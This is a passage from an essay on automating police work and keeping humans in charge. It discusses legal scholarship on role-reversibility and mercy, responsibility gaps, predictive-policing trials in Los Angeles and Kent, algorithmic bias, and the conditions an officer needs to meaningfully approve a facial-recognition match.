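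Both articles appeared before language models could write persuasive reasons. A current model's stated reasons might not be the ones that produced its answer, but the same is true of an officer's. According to Brennan-Marquez, American courts ask whether the police gave, or could have given, a convincing theory of the crime. In the convenience store robbery, a judge could check whether the stolen phone was on Cole's street, no matter who or what pointed it out. The duty to explain therefore rules out machines that give no reasons, but it does not require the reasons to come from a person.

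Brennan-Marquez also argues in favour of human judges because they exercise prudence, the practical wisdom to settle conflicts between values when no formula exists. On this view, automating prudence would require someone to write the formula. Language models have undermined that claim, since they respond to hard cases without such a formula. They may respond badly, but that is again an objection to the quality of their judgement. Keeping a person in charge even when a machine judges and explains well requires a reason to care who makes the decision.

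### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that people who make decisions in a democracy should themselves be subject to similar decisions, so that they could in principle change places with the people they judge. They call this role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and imagine being on trial instead, with worse luck. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison. On this view, if a machine decides the case, citizens are no longer governing themselves, even if its verdicts are better than a jury's.

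Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the jury as their main example, although they do not claim that anyone invented juries for this purpose. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. Their principle is that a machine's position in the community disqualifies it, however intelligent it becomes.

Human judges only partly meet the standard of role-reversibility. A judge with a large house is subject to the law against sleeping in doorways, but will almost certainly never break it. If being subject to the same law is enough, role-reversibility is mostly a matter of equal legal status. If the judge must also have a realistic chance of ending up in the defendant's position, much human judging fails the standard too.

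*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) makes the deeper objection that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. Democracies may need it when judges are human, but may be able to achieve the same ends without it when judges are machines. For example, subjecting human judges to the law reduces the danger that rulers will make harsh rules for others and exempt themselves. That danger may not arise with a machine, which has no friends to protect and cannot be sentenced, although the people who own or instruct the machine could bring it back.

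Henderson and Brennan-Marquez replied in the same journal with *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They place the idea in a tradition of thought about criminal justice that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca.

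A programmer could make a machine lenient, for example by having it reduce every tenth sentence or release first offenders. This leniency is not mercy if mercy is defined as something only a fellow human can give, as when someone who might need the same kindness decides to forgo a deserved punishment. That definition is reasonable, but it makes it less important that machines cannot show mercy. A defendant who goes home to his children because a machine shortened his sentence has received most of what he wanted, though not his community's forgiveness, which some defendants would value greatly and others hardly at all.

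Seneca's essay on mercy supports a version of this argument. He addressed the essay to Nero, an emperor whom no ordinary court could try, so he evidently did not think that people could show mercy only if they might face trial themselves. But he also reminded Nero that everyone has done wrong, and it is hard to see how that appeal could move a machine as it could an emperor. This suggests that the argument is stronger when it rests more on shared human weakness than on shared legal risk.

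The argument about juries is harder to apply to detectives, because they accuse people but do not convict them. If a machine identified Cole as the robber and a human jury then tried him, his fellow citizens would still decide his guilt. On that view, the community can let a machine investigate for the same reason it can let a laboratory instrument analyse blood.

But many suspects never face a jury, because they plead guilty or because the police release them after a night in a cell. Someone can lose a job over an arrest even if no charge follows. Police also make some of the most merciful decisions in the system, and often no court reviews them. A judge can be merciful only to people whom the police and prosecutors send to court, but an officer who finds a hungry fifteen-year-old with a stolen sandwich may pay for the sandwich and drive the child home.

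Role-reversibility therefore matters most when the police use power over a person, as in deciding whether to arrest Cole or invite him to the station. It matters little in determining whether a witness saw a red or a blue bicycle, because that question leaves no room for mercy. Choosing which lead to follow falls in between, because it exposes a person to suspicion but does not yet do anything to them. Someone who accepts the principle could consistently let a machine do most of the detection but require a person to decide on the arrest, the search and the charge.

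### Laws written for imperfect enforcement

Unlike mercy, which spares one person at a time, imperfect enforcement spares people in large numbers, usually because nobody was watching. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, from the team that asked 52 programmers to automate a speed limit, argue that this inefficiency is worth preserving. They point out that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that the police would miss most offences and overlook others. A machine that catches everyone makes those laws much harsher, although nobody has voted to change them.

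Suppose that a parking offence carries a fine of £100 and wardens catch one offender in fifty. On average, each offence costs the driver £2. Cameras that catch everyone raise that to £100. By installing them, a town might increase the average penalty fiftyfold, even if it would never have accepted the same increase in the fine. Hartzog and colleagues propose that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should conserve inefficiency by keeping human effort or delay at another.

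Gaps in enforcement have also given people room to show that a law is wrong. Parliament began to legalise sex between men in England and Wales only in 1967. If the police had detected every offence before then, many of the people whose lives and arguments helped change opinion would have been in prison.

One objection is that legislators can repeal bad laws and reduce excessive fines. Relying on the police to miss offences is a poor substitute, because people with cars, lawyers or private gardens may avoid being caught more often than others. The public also doesn't benefit when a murderer escapes because the police were inefficient, and the student whose phone was stolen would like the police to catch every robber.

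Hartzog and colleagues have a fair reply on minor offences. Equipment can arrive in a month, while legal reform may take decades, and in the meantime people live under a harsher version of the law. A government can build in some leniency. British police guidance, for instance, generally recommends no action against drivers until they exceed the speed limit by 10% plus 2 miles per hour. But a fixed margin is the same for everyone and makes no allowance for a driver rushing a bleeding child to hospital. That driver needs someone who can make an exception, or at least a quick way to reach such a person.

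Criminal investigation raises the same problem when software searches for more than the police set out to find. Detectives might examine the student's phone to learn whether he owed anyone money. A tool that flags every possible offence could also find messages about buying cannabis, a photograph of a friend driving without a seat belt and an illegally downloaded film. A detective working on the robbery can ignore these, but if the tool opens a case for each one, victims and witnesses will soon stop handing over their phones.

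This argument supports limiting what police detect and pursue, but it does not always favour human decisions. A thousand officers watching perfect camera footage could be as oppressive as a machine, and a machine that ignored minor offences could be less oppressive. Human officers are slow and expensive, which helps prevent excessive enforcement, and a police force could remove that protection without giving a machine any formal power.

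### Who answers for a mistake

When a detective arrests the wrong person, someone can ask the detective why. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold to account. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but the machine's makers may be unable to predict what it will do after training, and its operators may be unable to change what it does. Someone who thinks the state must always be able to answer for an arrest can conclude that it should not let such a machine make arrests.

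Suppose a machine orders Cole's arrest and the robber turns out to be another man. The supplier, the police and the officer who arrested Cole could each truthfully point to another's part in the arrest. The supplier could say that the police chose the score at which a face match counts as strong. The police could say that they followed the supplier's advice, and the officer could say that the system had already made the decision.

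One answer is that the law can decide who pays without finding anyone at fault. In England and Wales, a chief constable is already liable for the unlawful conduct of officers on duty, and Parliament could extend that liability to software. Cole would then get compensation, but it would come from public funds, and he might also want somebody to explain the arrest, apologise for it and face discipline if they had been careless.

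The gap is also less unusual than it sounds. An officer who arrests an innocent man on reasonable grounds has acted lawfully, so the present system already produces wrongful suspicion for which no one is to blame. Before a machine orders an arrest, people have also chosen to buy it, decided how much testing was enough and set the threshold for a match. A chief constable who deployed an untested system would be at fault even if nobody could have predicted what it would do to Cole. That leaves errors that no one could have foreseen even after careful testing. These resemble a detective's honest mistakes, except that the detective can explain them in court.

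Requiring an officer to approve each decision may not solve the whole problem, because the officer could be blamed for the machine's mistakes. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

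One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

In a more recent and less clear-cut case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver had been looking away from the road and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The driver was partly at fault, but the company had given one person the dull job of watching a car that rarely needed intervention, and relied on that person's attention as the last safeguard.

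An officer who approves arrests could end up in the same position. Suppose the system proposes forty arrests during an eight-hour shift. The officer has twelve minutes for each, sees a photograph and a score, and cannot open the original footage. If one of the arrests is wrong, the force can publicly blame the officer who signed it off, even though that officer had no real control over the decision. This is arguably worse than leaving nobody responsible, because it is unfair to the officer and lets the people who designed the process avoid scrutiny.

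In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that a constable making an arrest must personally have grounds for suspicion. Those grounds can come from what other people have said, but an order from a superior is not enough. It would be odd to let a constable rely simply on a machine's instruction when an inspector's would not be enough. A police force could also evade legal bans on solely automated decisions by having an officer merely sign the machine's decision.

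An officer who signs off on an arrest can fairly answer for that decision if they have the information, time, skill and authority to refuse. In Cole's case, the officer would need to see the footage and the other faces that the search returned, have an hour to check the phone's location, and be able to refuse the arrest without having to justify a missed target. The officer still could not answer for a threshold that headquarters had set or a fault that the supplier had hidden, so the force would also need to record who made those choices.

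## The argument for automated policing

People who want more automation in policing point out that an officer with the authority to refuse a machine's proposal can also use that authority badly. They see officers' discretion as the part of policing that most needs control, and would hand some of it to machines.

Hamilton and Shackelford (2025), in *Robocops to the Rescue?*, argue that police would commit less misconduct if they met the public face to face less often. Traffic is their best example because it accounts for most face-to-face contact between Americans and the police, which they put at nearly 54 million encounters in 2020. Sandra Bland, a Black driver, died in a Texas jail in 2015 after an officer arrested her over a minor traffic violation. If a camera had recorded the violation and a clerk had posted her a fine, no officer would have needed to speak to her. South Korea already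 detects traffic violations from a central office, using cameras and number-plate readers.

In Chicago, cameras seem to treat drivers more evenly than officers do. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data to estimate who drives on particular roads, then compared that with who received speed-camera tickets and whom the police stopped. In *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, the researchers explain that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but made up about 70% of the police stops.

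The comparison is imperfect because officers stop people for many things besides speeding, and the researchers had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhood to which the city posted the ticket. The city also decides where the cameras go, so they can burden some areas more than others even if each camera applies the same rule to every passing driver. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas of Chicago received about twice as many camera tickets as those in white areas.

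Hamilton and Shackelford would also send machines ahead of officers. In Mountain View, California, residents reported a man brandishing a knife. A drone showed that he had no visible weapon, and the police resolved the incident without force. Hamilton and Shackelford suggest that a drone might also have saved Sonya Massey and Roger Fortson in 2024. An Illinois deputy shot Massey in her home after she reported a prowler. Florida deputies shot Fortson, an airman, when he opened his door holding a gun that pointed at the floor. The suggestion is more convincing for Massey, since a drone could have looked for a prowler without anyone entering her kitchen. The deputies who shot Fortson had gone to the wrong flat, and they would probably have sent a drone to the same one.

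Even sceptics accept part of this argument. Hamilton and Shackelford count the law professor Elizabeth Joh among the opponents of police robots, but she acknowledges in *Policing Police Robots* that robots may reduce the danger to officers and make arrests and searches safer for suspects.

Automation can also cause encounters with police. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) describes how police in Arkansas held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a number-plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen. A speed camera replaces a roadside stop with a letter, but a stolen-car alert sends armed officers to someone they would otherwise have ignored. The argument that automation reduces encounters therefore supports speed cameras much better than number-plate readers used to find stolen cars.

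The weakest part of Hamilton and Shackelford's case is their claim that robots have an "inherent technological objectivity". But they also warn of biased software and new forms of abuse, and make 25 recommendations for regulation. Their follow-up, *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026), keeps the argument about encounters and proposes rules based on responsible use, accountability and openness.

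### Suspicion that a court could measure

Some supporters would extend automation beyond traffic enforcement and let software help decide whom police may stop. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) describes programs that search government data for people probably involved in crime. The programs determine whether the known facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, which only people used to do.

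Simmons (2020), in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, treats such suspicion as measurable and legally acceptable. The title refers to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to stop and frisk people without probable cause. In an earlier article, *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* (2016), Simmons set three conditions. The software must not rely on improper factors such as race. Someone must take account of facts about the particular suspect, either in the software or alongside it. Courts must quantify reasonable suspicion and probable cause.

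If a court required at least a 20% chance of finding a weapon to justify a frisk, a program that was right 25% of the time would pass and one that was right 5% of the time would fail. The court could apply the same test to officers, and many would fail it badly. In New York, police frisked about 2.3 million people between 2004 and 2012 and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks.

Officers' impressions of places have been no more reliable. Since *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), American police have been able to count a person's presence in a "high-crime area" towards reasonable suspicion. In *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, Grunwald and Fagan examined more than two million New York stops from 2007 to 2012. They found that officers called almost every block in the city high-crime, and that the label had almost no correlation with crime rates. The identity of the officer making the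 stop predicted the label better than the crime rate did. An ordinary crime map would have identified high-crime areas more accurately than the officers did.

These figures do not resolve Brennan-Marquez and Berman's objection to relying on a success rate alone. But a court could demand both a reason it can examine and evidence that searches based on that kind of reason usually succeed. In *Policing, Technology, and Doctrinal Assists*, Capers (2018) is also hopeful about technology and wants courts to encourage uses that make policing fairer and more open.

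### Comparing machines with people

Harvey complains that critics ask whether an algorithm is fair and transparent without asking the same about the people it would replace, who may be biased, tired or badly informed. Harvey argues that if a machine is better than these people, it is dangerous to keep using them. Harvey prefers to compare a system with the combined judgement of several experts, as in medicine, rather than with the worst officer, since "many algorithms are superior to a buffoon".

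Some machines do no better than people. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave short descriptions of defendants to online volunteers, who mostly had no experience of criminal justice. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the volunteers' pooled answers were right about 67% of the time. A court that bought the program to improve on human prediction may have gained very little.

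Supporters also point out that software does not get tired at the end of a night shift, panic when a suspect runs, or resent a family that once complained about it. This is an advantage, but it does not guarantee consistent judgement, because a language model's answer can change when someone rewords the question. Software can also record every input and output, which no detective could do by hand. The record can help people find mistakes if the force keeps it and lets outsiders read it.

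Comparing software with human detectives makes the least sense for crimes that no detective would investigate. Police in England and Wales close most reported thefts without identifying a suspect. When a bicycle is stolen, the alternative to software that compares the report with online adverts is usually no investigation, so even a mediocre program might return some bicycles to their owners. But a force that has no detective to look for the bicycle may also have none to check the program's answer, so wrongful accusations could be most common in the least serious cases.

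### Forecasting crime in Los Angeles and Kent

The best-known trials of automated police decisions compared a crime-forecasting model with the analysts who normally chose where officers should patrol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, because one burglary is often followed by another nearby. They divided each area into squares of 150 by 150 metres and estimated the rate of crime in each square at time *t*:

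λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, estimated from the previous 365 days. The sum has a term for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. A burglary on Monday therefore raises the forecast a lot for Tuesday but very little for next month.

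The researchers first tested the forecasts' accuracy without letting them affect patrols. The model and an analyst each chose 20 squares for every 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted how many of the area's crimes fell inside them. The test covered 58 days in Kent and, in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 117 days each for the model and the analyst.

| Area | Crimes in the model's squares | Crimes in the analyst's squares |
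|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The model captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day studying where prolific offenders lived and worked, while the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours on maps of recent crime. This is good evidence that a simple formula can beat trained people at choosing squares on a map.

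The evidence that the model reduced crime is weaker. On 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions, the researchers randomly chose whether officers received the model's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the marked squares. On the model's days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol in those squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. Mohler and colleagues estimated that, at average patrol levels, this amounted to a reduction of 4.3 crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

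Mohler and colleagues calculated the 7.4% against an estimate of crime without the patrols, although CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes, presents it as a comparison with analyst-led patrols. In a direct comparison in the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the relevant crimes on the 62 days when they used the model's map and 347 on the 62 days when they used the analyst's. The researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, so some of the link between more patrol and less crime could have arisen even if the patrols had prevented nothing. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts, and three others sat on its advisory board.

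These trials were about where to patrol, not who had committed a crime. Even in the Southwest accuracy test, only about one in a hundred of the model's squares contained a relevant crime during the shift. A forecast that is useful for planning patrols therefore gives an officer almost no reason to suspect someone in the square.

Police in Chicago did try to predict which people were most likely to shoot someone or be shot, and put them on a list. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 version, which contained 426 names. The people on it were no less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The success of the maps in Los Angeles and Kent is little evidence that software could have picked out Cole.

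### One biased officer and one biased system

The main objection to automation is that it spreads a mistake much further than any single person could. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call one person's prejudice "retail bias" and a system's "wholesale bias". They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. The caseworker handles 12 cases a day, 250 days a year, so the bias affects 3,000 people a year. If all 300 caseworkers in the organisation must use software with the same bias, it affects 900,000 people a year.

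A mild fault in software that makes every decision can do more harm than strong prejudice in a few detectives. Suppose a police force has 200 detectives, and each considers 100 innocent residents of one housing estate as possible suspects every year. A fair detective wrongly arrests two of them. Twenty of the detectives are prejudiced against the estate and wrongly arrest ten each, so prejudice causes 8 × 20 = 160 extra wrongful arrests a year. The force then gives all 20,000 decisions to software that wrongly arrests three residents in every hundred. That is one more per hundred than a fair detective, or 200 extra wrongful arrests a year.

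The result depends on how soon someone notices the fault. If an audit finds it after three months and the supplier corrects it, the software will have caused 50 extra arrests, whereas the prejudiced detectives would have gone on causing 160 every year. If nobody finds it for five years, the software will have caused 1,000, while the detectives would have caused 800.

A shared system also makes second opinions less useful. A colleague may disagree with a detective who wrongly suspects Cole, but if both rely on the same face search, their agreement adds almost no evidence. The same is true of a neighbouring force that bought the same product.

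But human bias can also extend across a whole police force. Officers share training, targets and habits, and New York's millions of frisks resulted from a policy rather than from a few bad officers. Comparing one prejudiced person with one prejudiced machine makes existing policing look more varied than it often is.

### Records that send police back to the same places

Software can also learn a bias from police records, because those records show where officers looked as well as where crime happened. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing but police have always patrolled the first more heavily, the first might account for 60 of every 100 recorded offences. If a program then sends 60% of patrols there, officers will find about 60% of next year's offences there too, and the records will never show that the districts are equal. If it sends every patrol to the district with the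 most recorded crime, the second district will soon disappear from the records.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published PredPol algorithm on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers to places where they would encounter Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

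The problem is smaller for crimes that victims report. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from the owners. Officers made more arrests in the squares chosen by the model than in those chosen by analysts, but not after adjusting for the higher crime in the model's squares. *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and also places the greatest risk in forecasts based on minor public-order offences. Victims' reports are incomplete too, however, and if people in one district have stopped calling the police, a model may send too few patrols there.

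Harvey says that engineers can easily correct such loops by resampling the data to represent ethnic groups more fairly. Resampling can spread patrols more evenly, but it cannot show how much crime the police missed. To estimate that, a force needs evidence that does not depend on its own patrols, such as a survey of victims, or it must send some patrols to randomly chosen places.

### When a machine's bias is easier to correct

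Supporters reply that bias is at least easier to find and remove in software than in people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made this argument in a 2019 newspaper essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. To detect racial bias among employers, he and a colleague had to send out thousands of fictitious job applications, and the result gave them no way to change the employers' minds. He later helped study software that chose patients for extra medical care. The software underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted how much their care would cost, and less money had been spent on them. Once the researchers understood this, they could greatly reduce the bias by changing what the software predicted.

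That correction was possible because the researchers had the software's scores and could compare them with medical records showing how ill people were. Police seldom have comparable records. The record of who committed burglaries is mostly a record of whom the police caught, so a program that copies the police's prejudices may appear accurate. A supplier may also refuse to let outsiders test its product.

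People must also agree on what counts as fair. In 2016 ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score had wrongly labelled about 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, but only about 23% of the white ones. The supplier replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both were largely right. Chouldechova (2017) proved that, when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot meet both standards. Someone has to decide which standard to use, and more testing cannot settle that question.

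People who accept that a policing tool is biased can still disagree about what to do about it. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports interviews with 18 people from community groups, universities and public bodies about a crime-forecasting tool in Chicago. Some saw its bias as a reason to change how police allocate patrols, while others saw it as a reason to reject such tools entirely.

Face searches come closest to meeting the conditions for correction, because testers can use photographs of people they can already identify. British government scientists tested the search that police run on their national photograph database and found that it falsely matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people. In 2024 police chiefs raised the score required for a match, which greatly reduced the difference. They soon reversed the change because forces complained of losing leads,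 according to documents reported by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates in December 2025. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no significant bias, but in the meantime police kept using a setting they knew was less fair.

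## The argument for machines that assist while people decide

Most police organisations use software to search, sort and summarise, and have a named person decide what to do with the result. In September 2023 every member of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together Britain's police leaders, endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing*. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios and Iannacci, 2026) describes the covenant as requiring AI to support human judgement, not replace it. College of Policing guidance likewise leaves the decision to a person, with AI as an adviser. In Australia, Victoria Police's *Enabling principles* forbid AI to exercise any police power alone. *Ethics and responsibility in the age of AI*, from ANZPAA, the police advisory agency for Australia and New Zealand, is less strict. It says AI should not "entirely"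 replace human judgement, which would let AI replace most of it.

Some critics of the police agree. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, insists that a human must make decisions and be liable for them, but it complains that police chiefs have not kept the covenant's promise of openness.

Chester County, a largely rural part of the United States, shows how the arrangement can work. Its sheriff told The Record that a seized phone can hold a terabyte of data, more than anyone can properly look through. He uses a program called TimePilot to summarise a conspiracy case and find relevant evidence, but checks the source before relying on anything it produces. Other American departments use similar software on cold cases and missing-person investigations, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026).

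### Different mistakes

The best practical reason to combine a person with a machine is that they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose software searching the bus footage misses one in ten of the frames that show the robber, and an officer watching the same footage misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in fifty of those frames.

That calculation assumes the officer watches all forty hours, which is the work the software was meant to save. More often the machine searches everything and the officer looks at what it returns. The officer can reject a frame that shows the wrong cyclist, but cannot find one that the software never displayed. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), officers tried a system that flags incidents in video from ground robots. They treated its alerts as a starting point,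 and the study concludes that people still need to look for subtle incidents and those at the edge of the picture. But five of the nine participants valued how the system filtered people and vehicles, because ruling out even a few wrong ones saved effort.

People may also be better at seeing which mistakes matter. In November 2025 police, officials, academics and companies spent a day and a half discussing and testing language models for police work. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant who observed that a transcript with 95% accuracy might still get a confession wrong, while one with 80% accuracy might have lost only the ums and ahs. An officer who knows the case can tell these errors apart. Participants also thought that a model and an experienced officer might disagree about what is important in a file. That is a reason to have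 both read it, though it does not prove that the officer is right.

The benefit shrinks when several machines work in sequence. Lawal, in *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection*, calls this "chaining". If a transcription program gets a street name wrong, a second program puts the wrong street in its summary, and a third uses the summary to rank suspects, the officer at the end sees three outputs that agree because they all contain the same mistake.

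The other main argument is accountability, since a detective can be made to answer for a decision. The drawback is that officers may also have to answer for a machine's mistakes. One of the 40 Police Scotland employees interviewed for *Beyond Use-Cases* (Kearney, Hron and colleagues, 2024) expected that officers or their bosses would have to explain such a mistake in court, because developers are so hard to hold to account. Victoria Police partly addresses this worry by accepting responsibility, as an organisation, for every decision that AI informs.

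### Thirty people rate thirteen uses

For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics for a day. They asked the group to judge which of 13 police uses of AI were acceptable, with racial bias particularly in mind. The community representatives were already working to reduce racial disparities, mostly through a national police programme, so they were not a sample of the public.

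Participants worked in six mixed groups and changed groups at lunchtime. For each use, they read a short information sheet, then rated it low risk (deploy with minimal checks), medium risk (deploy only in a specific context with rigorous checks) or unacceptable risk (do not deploy). The researchers scored these ratings 1, 3 and 5. Not every group rated every use.

| Use of AI | Average score | Groups calling it unacceptable |
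|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone will reoffend | 5.0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 4.2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3.8 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews | 3.0 | 1 |
| Forecasting crime hotspots | 3.0 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3.0 | 0 |
| Recruiting officers | 3.0 | 0 |
| Checking body-worn video for misconduct | 2.8 | 0 |
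| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 2.3 | 0 |
| Auditing police data for bias | 2.0 | 0 |
| Summarising community feedback | 1.8 | 0 |
| Answering the public's questions | 1.8 | 0 |
| Analysing community sentiment in public data | 1.4 | 0 |

Of the three uses that averaged above medium, the groups rejected only the prediction of reoffending outright, though Jorgensen and colleagues describe all three that way. All four groups that rated it called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, and some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend. Three of the five groups that rated victim prediction would have allowed it with rigorous checks.

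Groups generally accepted tools that gave an officer more information and distrusted those that might replace the officer's judgement. This supports the assist-and-decide position, but the score for a tool that advises whether to continue an investigation complicates it. A person still makes the decision, yet three of five groups would have banned the tool. I think they had good reason to be wary. If an officer arrests Cole on bad advice, his lawyer will probably challenge it. But if an officer drops the student's case on bad advice, the police gather no more evidence, and nobody may ever learn that the advice was bad.

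Workshop participants were more welcoming to AI than the Police Scotland staff had been. The staff distanced themselves from facial recognition and individual risk scores, and hardly any wanted crime forecasting. At the workshop, most groups accepted live facial recognition for serious crimes, and no group that rated hotspot forecasting ruled it out. This is weak evidence that communities trust police AI more than the police do, because half the workshop's participants were police. The Scottish study also relied on open interviews in 2023 about the next five to ten years, not on ratings. The clearest agreement between the two studies is that participants disliked scoring individuals. Jorgensen and colleagues warn forces and suppliers not to cite the ratings as community approval, because even the low-risk uses came with conditions.

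### A tool that links its summaries to the sources

Jorgensen and colleagues cite a missing-persons investigation tool designed by Labedzka and others as an example of software that leaves the reasoning to officers. The tool uses a language model to summarise the records and fixed rules to turn data into visual displays, and officers can follow links from the summary to its sources.

Suppose a 78-year-old man with dementia has disappeared, and the summary mentions that he once walked to the railway station. The officer follows the link to a report from six years ago, when the man lived in another town. The summary was accurate, but a search team relying on it alone would have gone to the wrong place. A display drawn by fixed rules has a different advantage, in that it always produces the same picture from the same records, although it repeats any errors in them.

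A link lets the officer check what the summary includes, but not find what the model left out. The tool also depends on what earlier officers wrote down, which is why a senior officer in the Police Scotland study encouraged colleagues to record more about people with dementia. A force would need to find out whether officers still follow the links at three in the morning, when a search team is waiting.

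Other designs apply the same idea. For video, participants in the November 2025 workshop preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because readers of a story tend to infer things the footage does not show. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend plain description, such as the time a suspect entered a room, without suggesting that he entered "suspiciously". The crime-linkage tool in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) helps analysts decide whether one offender committed several crimes. It displays its predictions alongside non-AI evidence about the offender's behaviour.

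### What it takes to decide

One participant in the November workshop asked which human should be in the loop, and when, and said it "can't just be any human". Lawmakers have their own tests of human involvement, but in practice a person needs the same four things to decide on an arrest as to be fairly held responsible for it: information, time, skill and the authority to refuse. A person who lacks any of these is mostly just signing off on the machine's result. The face search that returned Cole shows what each requires.

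Even with the footage and the other candidates, the officer can make little use of a score without knowing how often matches with that score are wrong for footage of that quality and for people who look like Cole. Investigators in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) similarly wanted a report that justified the tool's output and gave the reason for each score.

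Officers need time to check a match because comparing the two photographs again is a weak test. The software picked Cole because he resembles the man in the footage, so even a false match will look convincing. If 10 of every 100 top matches are wrong, an officer who only compares faces might catch two or three of them, while one who has an afternoon to check phone records and travel cards might catch eight. Managers who count the minutes saved will discourage officers from checking those records. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers may be working faster simply because they accept whatever the model produces.

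Live facial recognition makes this harder because the person is walking away. An officer who receives an alert may have a few seconds to decide whether to approach. That may be long enough to decide to ask for a name, but an arrest should wait until the officer has checked who the person is.

The skill required is partly technical. An officer must know that if the robber's photograph is not in the database, the search may still return whoever looks most like him. The rest is ordinary detective work, such as thinking of an innocent reason for Cole to be outside the shop. Ogbonna and colleagues propose giving experienced officers priority access to language models, and occasionally making officers do some tasks without the models so that they keep the ability. The first proposal is awkward because experienced officers retire, and their successors will have learned the job using the software.

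Authority is the easiest condition to grant in a written policy, but Police Scotland's officers feared formal or informal pressure to follow AI suggestions against their own judgement. An officer should be able to reject Cole's match without a supervisor's permission. A force can roughly check whether officers have this authority in practice by counting how often they reject matches. If they have approved 500 in a row, either the software is extraordinarily accurate or the officers aren't really deciding.

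Even an officer who meets all four conditions can miss a fault in the system as a whole. In March 2026 Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, it missed wanted people more often when they were not Black. The system produces no alert when it misses a person, so no officer could have noticed this while checking alerts, and someone has to test the system separately.

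### When the person makes the result worse

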